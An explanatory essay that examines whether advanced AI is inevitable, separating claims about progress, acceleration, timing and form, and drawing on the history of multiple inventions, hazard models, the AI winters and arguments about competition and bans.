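# Is the course of AI development inevitable? Separating progress, acceleration and uncertainty

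## What the claims of inevitability, progress, acceleration and uncertainty say

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Many of the people who build AI, and many who fear it, say advanced AI is inevitable, meaning that it will come whatever governments, companies and voters decide. This idea comes from technological determinism, an older idea in the history of technology. It matters in practice because a legislator who believes it has little reason to try to slow AI development. People who call AI inevitable usually add that its capabilities are improving, that the improvement is speeding up, and that nobody knows where it leads. These four claims need different evidence, and a person can accept that AI is improving without accepting the other three.

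All four claims appear within a few paragraphs of an essay that the economics writer Noah Smith published on his blog, Noahpinion, in November 2026. Smith discusses the intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems become good enough to improve their own successors (recursive self-improvement) and their capabilities then grow at a runaway pace. He thinks commentators spend too much effort arguing over whether one is near.

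His claim about progress is the least controversial. He says everyone agrees that capabilities are improving at a steady, rapid rate, and he supports this with a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one ECI score per model. The highest scores belong to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

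Smith reports a dispute over acceleration and leaves it open. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the same blog in September 2026, saw no sign of a speed-up, while the evaluation group METR concluded from internal data at the AI company Anthropic that progress had sped up in late 2025. Smith is even less definite about dates. He mentions 2032 and 2028 as years in which an explosion might come, adds "or something like that", and uses them only to illustrate that a slowdown would delay it by just a few years. He is much firmer about inevitability, writing that "if an intelligence explosion is possible, it's going to happen".

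That last sentence does not follow from the ECI chart, because inevitability is a claim about choices developers did not make, and the chart shows only what they achieved under the choices they made. Smith seems aware of this, since he adds a separate argument from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the competitive advantage of automation is too great for any law to hold it back. The claim of inevitability therefore depends on a theory of how people behave when they compete, which might be right but which the chart cannot establish.

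### Capability as a curve

Let C(t) be the capability of the best model at time t, on some stated measure. Progress means that C rises, so its slope is positive. Acceleration means that the slope itself rises. A train holding a steady 300 kilometres an hour is fast but not accelerating. Similarly, Naam expects AI progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology, but not to accelerate.

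Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on how it is measured. Suppose that the length of task a model can finish doubles every four months, from one hour to two, four and then eight. Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, because the gains are one, two and four hours, but it is steady when measured in doublings, because there is one per period. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that AI is accelerating can't be checked unless it names the measure.

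Nobody knows which curve AI capability will follow, so there is a spread of possible curves, each with some probability. These curves reach a given level of capability on different dates, and they stand at different levels in a given year. The spread of dates and the spread of levels can differ greatly in width. If the threshold is 60 points above today's score, a slope of 15 points a year reaches it in four years and a slope of 10 takes six. The effect is larger for curves that bend. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. He also complains that people who argue about dates often have different thresholds in mind, and so may not disagree at all.

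A claim of inevitability also requires a separate spread of curves for each course of action, a, that people could realistically take. Arrival is inevitable if the curves cross the threshold under every one of those actions. In terms of probability, the lowest value of P(arrival | a) across those actions must be close to one.

An ordinary forecast is a different number. It averages over what people will probably do:

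P(arrival) = Σ P(a) × P(arrival | a)

A forecaster can be very confident that something will happen only because she is confident that nobody will stop it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody halts AI development, in which case advanced AI is certain to arrive, and a 10% chance of a halt, after which the chance of arrival is 50%. The overall probability of arrival is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. Arrival is still not inevitable, because people could choose to halt development, which would cut the probability to 50%.

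Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find both kinds of claim among people who expect AI to transform society. In the "strong" version, which is Vinge's, the transformation is bound to come. In the "weak" version, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, it depends on two conditions: current trends in technology must continue, and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) must prove feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely but neither was guaranteed. Fisher and Severini add that belief in the transformation creates pressure to get there first. In the notation above, that belief can raise the forecast, P(a), without making any alternative less available.

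Much of the argument is then about which actions are available. Smith believes that people could engineer a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but does not believe at all in a complete halt. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician whom Common Dreams quoted the same month, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately and governments to negotiate a deal with China. Two people with these views could agree about every point on the ECI chart and still disagree about inevitability, because only one of them considers a halt a real option.

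None of this depends on whether the universe is deterministic in the physicist's sense, because paths that include chance events can still converge on the same outcome. In the philosophy of history, *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a chapter published by Leiden University, treats inevitability as convergence, in which all or most of the possible paths lead to the same place. Contingency is the opposite, in which small differences at the start lead to large ones later.

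### Five questions inside one word

"AI is inevitable" has no definite meaning until somebody says which outcome is meant. At least five questions hide in it:

1. Is advanced AI possible?
2. Will it arrive?
3. When?
4. In what form?
5. With what consequences for society?

People have long doubted that machine intelligence is possible. Fisher and Severini recount the arguments of John Searle and Colin McGinn, philosophers of mind who held that intelligence may depend on features of biology that no machine can have. These arguments challenge the claim that machines could have minds more than the claim that they could do the work. If intelligence is defined by performance, a system that does the job qualifies, whatever happens inside it.

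Vinge and Smith go straight from the claim that advanced AI is possible to the claim that it will arrive, but possibility alone doesn't establish this. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, concede that this looks like a genuine counterexample, though they are about as committed to inevitability as anyone in print (they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs). They answer that cloning would take decades or more to give anyone an advantage, whereas AI gives one immediately. That may well be correct, but it adds a premise about the size and speed of the advantage.

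Being certain that a technology will arrive also leaves open when it will arrive. Barnett and colleagues say that people who ban a technology "only delay the inevitable", which assumes that people can change the date. Confident believers also have a poor record of predicting dates. Fisher and Severini trace such predictions back to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected technological progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 1983, Vinge thought the technical route to the Singularity was unpredictable but also unimportant, because he was surer that the Singularity would happen.

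Politicians sometimes reason in the other direction, concluding that delay is futile because advanced AI is certain to arrive. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, cites Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said of the proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". The study traces his view to a belief in technological inevitability that industry witnesses encouraged; an executive of the chip maker NVIDIA had said that the genie was already out of the bottle. But even if advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually, legislators could still postpone it, so Blumenthal would need some other reason to think that they can't or won't.

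People in the industry disagree about what form advanced AI will take. Barnett and colleagues consider whether developers could build tools that assist workers and stop short of autonomous agents that replace them, and they call this a false choice. They give the example of cleaning a dirty room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, while a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They argue that the second approach wins because it scales. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, sounds just as sure that advanced AI will arrive, but takes nearly the opposite view of its form. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote in November that superintelligence is very close, that "this path is not inevitable", and that the industry's belief otherwise is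 lazy thinking. Fithian complained that Wang never described the other path.

Knowing the form would still not settle the consequences. In a July 2026 post on Noahpinion, Smith wrote as if the intelligence explosion had already begun, but remarked how little had changed. People still drove to work and collected their pay, employment had held up, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. One observer's account from early in the process is weak evidence about the long run, but it shows that someone can believe the explosion has begun and still be unsure what follows. People can also be certain about the consequences alone. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the rhetoric of several opposed camps and finds a form of determinism in each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, considers doom nearly certain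 if development continues, but believes international cooperation could still prevent it. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which rejects talk of inevitable technology, expects AI to reinforce existing inequality unless people organise against it.

The combinations multiply quickly. A few of them:

| Position | Pace of progress | Can people prevent arrival? | Date | Who is close to it |
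|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but stoppable | Fast | Yes, by halting training | Soon, if nobody acts | Fithian, in Common Dreams |
| Fast, no explosion in sight | Fast, without measured acceleration | A separate matter | Open | Naam |
| Probably soon, and movable | Fast, perhaps much faster in 2027 | At least delay it, by collective action | Wide spread | TheZvi |
| Certain arrival, unknown date | Any | No, only delay it | Not given | Barnett and colleagues |
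| Slow but unstoppable | Slow | No | Distant | A hypothetical forecaster who expects a century of small gains and no effective ban |

No famous advocate holds the position in the "slow but unstoppable" row, which is probably why people so easily mistake speed for inevitability. Something can be slow but hard to stop, like a glacier, or very fast but able to stop at will, like a sprinter.

### Hard and soft determinism

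Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The classic statement is Karl Marx's remark that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with starting the modern debate. The view combines two claims, and one can hold either without the other. The first, that technology develops by its own logic, bears on the list's questions about arrival, date and form. The second, that technology shapes society, bears on the question about consequences.

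EBSCO's *Technological determinism* distinguishes hard determinists, who regard technology as an independent and uncontrollable force, from soft determinists, who leave room for human agency in how technology affects people. Barnett and colleagues are hard determinists about AI. They think physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation to a first approximation, with "roughly" the same technologies arriving in "roughly" the same order. In their view, humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than a captain steering a ship. Luke Drago takes a soft position in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute. He accepts that technological forces are powerful but denies that they are the only ones, arguing that people have steered technology before and could build AI that keeps humans involved.

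Historians of technology were debating whether its course is inevitable long before language models existed. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the question and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, recounted the debate in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Writers of the 1960s to 1980s, such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, credited technology with something like a will of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied archives and workshops and found that people had pursued rival designs and reached many dead ends. Even the form of the bicycle had not been settled in advance. By the time Dafoe was in graduate school at Cornell, the constructivists around him regarded determinism as a straw man that no serious person defended.

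Dafoe thinks that critics of technological determinism dismissed too much. He observes that researchers who study technology up close tend to find choice, while those who study whole centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He compares them to scientists who study water. Some explain ripples by wind or thrown stones, while one eccentric correctly notices that the water level follows the Moon but cannot explain how. For AI, this suggests that the same decision can look free or forced depending on how closely one looks. One laboratory can cancel a model, but the field may carry on much as before.

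*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes a similarly balanced view of determinism in scenario-writing. Determinism helps forecasters identify hard limits, such as the energy that AI systems in physical machines will need, and map probable courses of development. But it understates how much institutions and interests shape that development, so forecasters who rely on it will tend to miss the points at which someone could intervene.

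Dafoe sees something close to inevitability in the timing of AI's breakthroughs. For decades, training compute, the total calculation used to build a model, cost too much for researchers to show the worth of some well-known ideas about neural networks. Once it became cheap, he argues, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody would soon have found what worked. This is a general claim about how discovery happens, so historians can test it on older inventions.

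## Whether inventions arrive whatever anyone chooses

Dafoe's claim about neural networks, that somebody would soon have found what worked, is an example of the argument from discovery. According to this argument, natural laws determine which machines can work, so inventors find workable designs much as explorers find islands. Each invention makes others possible, as lens grinding did for the telescope. Many people want the money, fame or power that can come from being first, so someone will take the next step, and if that person loses interest, someone else will take it soon afterwards. The same reasoning implies that someone will build advanced AI if machines can do most cognitive work.

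Barnett and colleagues make the strongest recent case for this view. They borrow the "tech tree" from strategy games, where players must unlock one technology before they can build the next, and claim that humanity discovers the real tree rather than creating it. They point to independent inventors who reached the same result at about the same time, and to isolated civilisations that ended up with similar tools. For an example from AI, they estimate from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later.

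That example looks less automatic because the computing power depended on how much customers chose to spend on NVIDIA's chips. If they had bought fewer chips, GPT-4 would have become possible later.

Technologies do depend on one another in the way the essay describes. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to map these dependencies, which so far covers more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and over 1,700 links between them. One chain runs from the Colt revolver to the film camera, through an astronomer who adapted the revolving mechanism in 1874 to photograph Venus crossing the sun. But the map's maker warns that nobody can extrapolate from it to the next big technology. An invention has to wait for those it depends on, but once they exist, the links don't determine whether people will make it.

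Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful version of the argument because it is conditional. Under the conjecture, if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It covers capabilities, such as flight or automated reasoning, but doesn't specify when they will arrive or which designs will provide them.

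Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop something within their reach even though research in general continues. The second possibility matters most for AI, since a world that refused to build advanced AI could still fund medicine, physics and better batteries. The conjecture also applies only if development efforts continue, which isn't guaranteed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported it as genuine, a nuclear war might have followed and ended most development efforts for a long time.

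### What simultaneous inventions show

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for nearly the same telephone. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples.

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of inventions made independently by more than one person. AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, gives the count as 148. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. In *Convergence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes them asking whether the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented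 independently, was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 examples of multiple discovery, according to a passage by the writer Brian Potter that the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) reprinted. Merton also noticed that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century. Mark Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that separate teams had invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Many of the exceptions came from accidents or errors in an experiment. Accidents are hard to repeat, but anybody with the same tools can repeat a deliberate search, such as the one companies are now making for advanced AI.

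Bell and Gray had heard much of the same news about telegraphy, so they are an imperfect test of what happens without a particular inventor. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes a better one. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish kept many of his discoveries to himself, and other scientists later made the same discoveries independently, so the history of those ideas was almost the same as if he had never had them.

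All of this is good evidence that a single inventor is replaceable. If Bell had given up in January 1876, the world would still have had a telephone, credited to Gray. By the same reasoning, a researcher who resigns from an AI company probably has little effect on whether advanced AI arrives, if others carry on with the same money and machines.

But the lists don't show that the money and machines are replaceable. Without Bell, Gray would still have had the same patent law, telegraph industry and prospect of getting rich. Testing the stronger claim would require a comparison with a country where nobody would pay for telephone research, or where the law forbade it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, for example, both had jet engines running by the spring of 1937. Either could have replaced the other, but both were working in countries that were rearming. Whittle had earlier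 let his patent lapse because the Air Ministry would not pay the renewal fee, so even then official interest was not guaranteed.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators turn their attention to the problem. Social needs or developments within the science can attract that attention. A government that outlawed a line of research or stopped funding it would directly affect the number of investigators. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's claim that multiples (independent discoveries of the same thing) are the dominant pattern in science, but he was describing what happens when people are already working on a problem.

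### How often inventors duplicate one another

Even a long list of multiple discoveries doesn't show how common they are, because its compilers looked for multiples and did not count other discoveries. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together studies that tried to count everything, at least within one field.

In 1966, Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic scientists whether somebody else had anticipated their current project, and 1.2% said yes. If they were on average halfway through, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure they solve in a shared data bank, usually before publication. Multiple teams had independently worked on the structures of 2.9% of proteins. Painter and colleagues searched papers on evolutionary medicine for new technical words that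 later papers took up. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy considers that figure too high, since one author might have written both papers.

The figure from patents is far lower. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 decisions in such disputes between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

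Clancy then asks what these rates imply for an idea whose discoverer gives up. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. On those numbers, most abandoned ideas would go unpublished for at least 20 years, which is close to the opposite of what Ogburn and Thomas concluded.

The two results are compatible because they concern different inventions. Clancy's rates describe typical papers and patents, which matter little. Lemley's surveys cover significant technologies, which many more people work on. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it stays lost for 20 years is about 12%. Clancy concludes that science and technology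 are like a tree whose main trunk is robust but whose branches and twigs could have grown in other places. He thinks the ideas most easily lost are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, since few people work on them before then.

Advanced AI is now very far from that fragile group. Several of the world's largest companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and when one team gets a useful result, several others are probably close behind. This redundancy supports the argument from discovery, but only while the spending that produces it continues.

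### The inventions nobody made

Every list of multiples also leaves out feasible ideas that nobody pursued. Those ideas left no patents or papers, so historians can't find them by sampling the record more carefully.

Suppose, as a simple model, that over some period each feasible idea attracts inventors independently and at random, with an average of one inventor per idea. The number of inventors per idea then follows a Poisson distribution. About 26% of the ideas have two or more inventors, 37% have exactly one, and 37% have none. A historian sees only the ideas that somebody had, and about 42% of those have more than one inventor. That would look like strong evidence that ideas are "in the air", even though more than a third of the feasible inventions were never made.

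The real average is unknown, but it must be far above one for a technology as valuable as the telephone. Still, some useful inventions came very late. According to Asterisk, people had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and blown glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By then Europe already had mechanical clocks. The Soviet engineer Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in 1962. (Roughly) Daily cites the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

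All three inventions eventually arrived, as a determinist would expect. But they fit less well with the claim by Barnett and colleagues that once the prerequisites are in place, "invention follows quickly". The 35-year gap between Losev's diode and the American ones matters a great deal for a policy meant to hold for 30 years.

### Separate societies as a test

Kelly imagines rewinding history and replaying it. If the same inventions appeared in much the same order each time, technology would be inevitable. He concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require replaying history more than once, with different disturbances. Nobody can do that, but comparing societies that lost contact with each other, or never had any, is a partial substitute.

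When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem that societies face.

They also list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations developed independently, but Drago disputes the example. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts. They had no potter's wheel either, although the Maya built raised and paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that the region lacked suitable draught animals. Drago doubts it, because people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded the cargo onto their backs. He argues that determinists must accept either that societies have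 some say in which technologies they pursue or that the best solution to a problem sometimes goes uninvented. A determinist could answer that Mexico has adopted the wheel in the five centuries since contact with Europe. That is evidence that useful inventions spread, but we still don't know whether Mesoamericans would have built carts by themselves.

When war cuts scientists off from each other, their research diverges faster than the Aztec example would suggest. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85% relative to their earlier share. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy describes, translated the titles of papers into English and measured how similar they were. Before 1914, an American paper's title was about as similar to the closest German titles as to the closest American ones.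 A gap then opened and widened every year until the war ended.

The Cold War largely separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, while Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind. Yet the total output of mathematics and its citation rates did not change much after the Soviet Union collapsed and the two communities merged again. Clancy suggests that either the most important ideas had crossed the border anyway or both sides had found them independently. The second explanation would fit his view that the most important ideas are likely to be discovered even if history goes differently.

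Together, these cases favour a modest kind of convergence. Societies with similar needs tend to acquire similar broad capabilities, but the details, order and timing differ, with gaps that sometimes last centuries. Barnett and colleagues claim only that the technologies and their order will be "roughly" the same, which is loose enough that these cases could hardly contradict them. Drago complains that their position is unfalsifiable, since a determinist can dismiss any missing technology as late or unimportant.

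The same technology can have different effects in different places. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, while European printers needed a few dozen letters. Movable type therefore changed Europe much more quickly. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the invention of movable type would still have had to work out most of its history.

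### A determinist's objection

The blogger Keller rejects the Mechanize essay but identifies as a technodeterminist in *Water Above the Ocean*. Keller's examples are rice farming, which requires shared irrigation, and wheat, which suits family farms. Keller believes that much about a society can be predicted from such differences in production. In the terms of the previous section, Keller accepts that technology shapes society but disputes what Barnett and colleagues conclude about choice.

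Keller disputes their image of humanity as a stream running down to a valley floor, pointing out that a lot of the world's water is not in the sea. Some sits in mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live largely without modern machinery, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. Even strong pressure in one direction does not mean that everything has already arrived or ever will.

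The Amish show that a group can opt out of a technology, but not that the whole world can, since the country they live in has adopted the technologies they refuse. The difference is crucial for advanced AI, because it would exist if even one developer built it.

Keller's argument that the route matters even if the destination is fixed is more persuasive. Britain was probably going to lose its empire whatever happened, yet Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, Keller argues that if automation is coming, moving faster leaves less time to prepare, and people who speed it up are responsible for that. Keller doesn't want the United States to stop AI development on its own, and worries about the people who would die because of a delay. The disagreement with Barnett and colleagues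 is therefore partly about responsibility. They treat acceleration as joining something that would happen regardless, while Keller thinks they need to justify the lost time.

### Order and form in the history of AI

AI's own history is long enough to test some of this. Twice, most of its funders gave up, beginning periods that researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the government withdrew support from most university groups. American military funders were cutting back at about the same time. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had written from specialists' knowledge. It shrank again after 1987, when the market collapsed for the specialised computers that ran many of those programs.

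A determinist can point out that the field recovered from both winters. Funders had left because AI disappointed them, and the field recovered because they changed their minds. Nobody was trying to prevent AI development, so the winters provide little evidence about how well a ban would work. They may not even have delayed progress much. If Dafoe is right that computing was still too expensive to show what neural networks could do, then more grants in 1975 would have produced more papers but not a language model. The winters do show that effort on AI can fall steeply and stay low for years even while the work remains legal.

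The form of AI also depended on events outside the field. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the method for training networks with many layers, which makes it a clear multiple by the standards of Ogburn and Thomas. But it took decades before there was hardware that could exploit it.

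That machine was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that engineers had designed for video games. Drawing a scene and training a neural network both involve doing many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team trained a network of similar size on three machines fitted with GPUs.

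Hooker's account can support either side. On the determinist reading, cheap parallel computing was bound to come, from games or from somewhere else, and neural networks were bound to follow. On the other reading, people who wanted better games chose the winning approach to AI without knowing it. The two readings differ mostly over the form AI would take. Without a games industry, neural networks would probably have come later, and another approach might have had a chance to succeed first. Hardware can't explain why every losing approach failed, since expert systems had specialised computers and still lost. But manufacturers now build chips specifically for neural network calculations, which makes it harder for a rival approach to catch up.

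MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the example of the refrigerator, which could have run on gas. The essay attributes the electric motor's success to the electricity industry's influence over consumers, and claims that in technological change "nothing is historically necessary". The example shows only that companies could influence how a refrigerator worked. It is little evidence of whether households would have ended up with some way to keep food cold.

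Drago argues that more recent decisions could have gone differently. Google published its paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, when it could have kept the design secret. OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, which most people inside the company did not expect to succeed, and the investment boom followed. Drago concludes that these choices brought general intelligence decades closer.

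They plausibly sped things up, but "decades" is hard to defend. His evidence is that expert forecasts of its arrival have shortened dramatically since 2020, but they would also have shortened if the technology had simply turned out to be easier than experts thought. Clancy's results suggest a smaller effect. Once researchers could see that large language models worked, they had good reason to pursue them, and another team would probably have made the same progress soon after. A decision made before an idea looks promising can matter more, because there may be no other team pursuing it.

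### From possible to eventual

The argument from discovery often ends with the claim that advanced AI must arrive eventually, even if it is unlikely in any given year, because there will always be more years. Whether this follows depends on how the yearly chance changes.

The hazard is the rate at which something happens per year, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all the years until a date T gives the total hazard, and the probability of arrival by then is

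P(arrival by T) = 1 − exp(−total hazard up to T)

With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the total hazard after 50 years is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The probability of arrival by then is 1 − exp(−2.5), or 92%, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

If the hazard starts at 5% a year and halves every decade, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.05 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.72. The probability that the technology *ever* arrives is therefore 1 − exp(−0.72), or about 51%. This leaves a 49% chance that nobody ever builds it, even though it could arrive in any future year.

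| Hazard | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% a year | 39% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Zero for 20 years, then constant 5% | 0% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Starts at 5%, falls to a half after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on | 29% | 59% | 70% | 100% |
| Starts at 5%, halves every decade | 30% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

"Possible, therefore eventual" thus assumes that the hazard does not fade, or fades only slowly, because eventual arrival is certain only if the total hazard over time grows without limit. In the third row, the hazard shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the total still grows without limit. The second row matches the claim that bans "only delay the inevitable", since the ban holds for 20 years, then lapses and leaves the hazard exactly where it was. The bottom row could describe a prohibition that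 grows stronger as institutions and habits form around it, or a field that people gradually abandon.

Clancy raises the same doubt about his own 20-year calculation, which used a constant chance of rediscovery. He suggests the chance could rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge and make a missing idea easier to find, or fall if researchers move on to other topics.

The hazard depends on the number of serious attempts each year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The argument from discovery is mostly about the chance of success. As chips get cheaper and researchers learn more, an attempt to build advanced AI becomes more likely to work, and people seldom forget how to do something once they have learned it. Determinists have a strong case here, which suggests that the hazard from any given level of effort will rise over time.

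The number of attempts depends on what people decide to fund, permit and work on. If nobody tries, the hazard is zero, however easy the task has become. But the hazard could still be substantial with only a handful of secret projects, because each would by then have a better chance of succeeding than any attempt has today. A permanent halt would therefore have to become more effective as the technology became easier to develop. Barnett and colleagues expect every such halt to fail, because whoever defects first would gain too large an advantage over everyone else.

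## Whether competition leaves developers any choice

The expectation that somebody will always defect comes from the argument from selection. In this argument, one firm or state adopts a useful technology and becomes richer or better armed than its rivals. The rivals then copy it or lose customers, territory or people to it. Either way, a growing share of the world uses the technology, even if most people would have preferred that nobody had it. The argument from discovery explains why inventions become available, but not why people who dislike them use them anyway.

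Farming may have spread this way. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median human probably declined between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution, which is puzzling if history is just the sum of what people try to achieve. Selection could explain the decline, because a field of grain feeds more people than the same area of forest, so farmers could outnumber foragers and push them off the land even if each farmer ate worse.

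Some critics of determinism compare a new technology to an open door. *Why do we need social singularity?* takes the metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who holds that people make a choice both when they invent something and when they use it. Dafoe accepts that technology only opens the door, but adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He says many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one of them gains an advantage from it, the pressure eventually reaches all the others.

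In 2015 Dafoe named this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Competition constrains which combinations of technology and social organisation can last, but it does not determine which particular machine is developed. He applies the idea mainly at large scales, such as states and economies over decades.

The mechanism also requires that the technology provide a real advantage, that its users be able to turn that advantage against people who abstain, and that the abstainers have no protection. The Amish, for example, can do without tractors because their neighbours don't invade them.

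Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that the strength of the pressure to adopt new technology depends on how intensely states compete, because leaders speed up adoption out of fear of attack or coercion by other countries. If that is right, diplomacy that made states less afraid of each other would also make it easier for them to decline a technology.

When a single firm holds back, competition can cancel out much of the effect. Dafoe describes societies as systems that sometimes counteract attempts to change them. If one AI company closed, for instance, its customers and many of its researchers would move to rivals, so the total effort going into AI development would fall by less than the company's share.

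The argument has a gap when people apply it to advanced AI, because selection works on technologies that somebody already uses. A software firm that ignores today's models may well lose business to one that uses them. But nobody has advanced AI yet, so companies racing to build it are acting on an expected advantage. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes testimony from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who estimated the value of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across many tasks, at $14 quadrillion or more. He called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Such a forecast can attract investment whether or not it is correct.

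### Vinge's argument about bans

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that advances in automation offer such compelling competitive advantages, whether economic, military or even artistic, that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

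The argument that someone else would build advanced AI anyway is a good reason not to expect one country to prevent it alone. It is a weaker reason to think that the country's ban would achieve nothing, since the other developers may be years behind. If the leading country stopped while two years ahead and its rivals carried on at their old pace, advanced AI would arrive about two years later. The delay would be longer if the rivals had been relying on the leader's published research. The ban would also change who builds it first, which a government might care about more than the date.

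But Vinge claims more than this, because he imagines all the governments being afraid at once. If they all enforced a ban, anyone who still developed the technology would have to be a government that broke its word or a group that hid from all of them. Hiding would have seemed easier given how Vinge pictured the technology than it does now. He thought superhuman intelligence might also emerge from large computer networks or from close links between people and computers, and inspectors looking for AI projects would have missed both. Today's most advanced models come from companies that spend billions on data centres, which are much harder to hide. A universal ban might still fail, but Vinge needs a separate argument that governments couldn't agree on it or enforce it.

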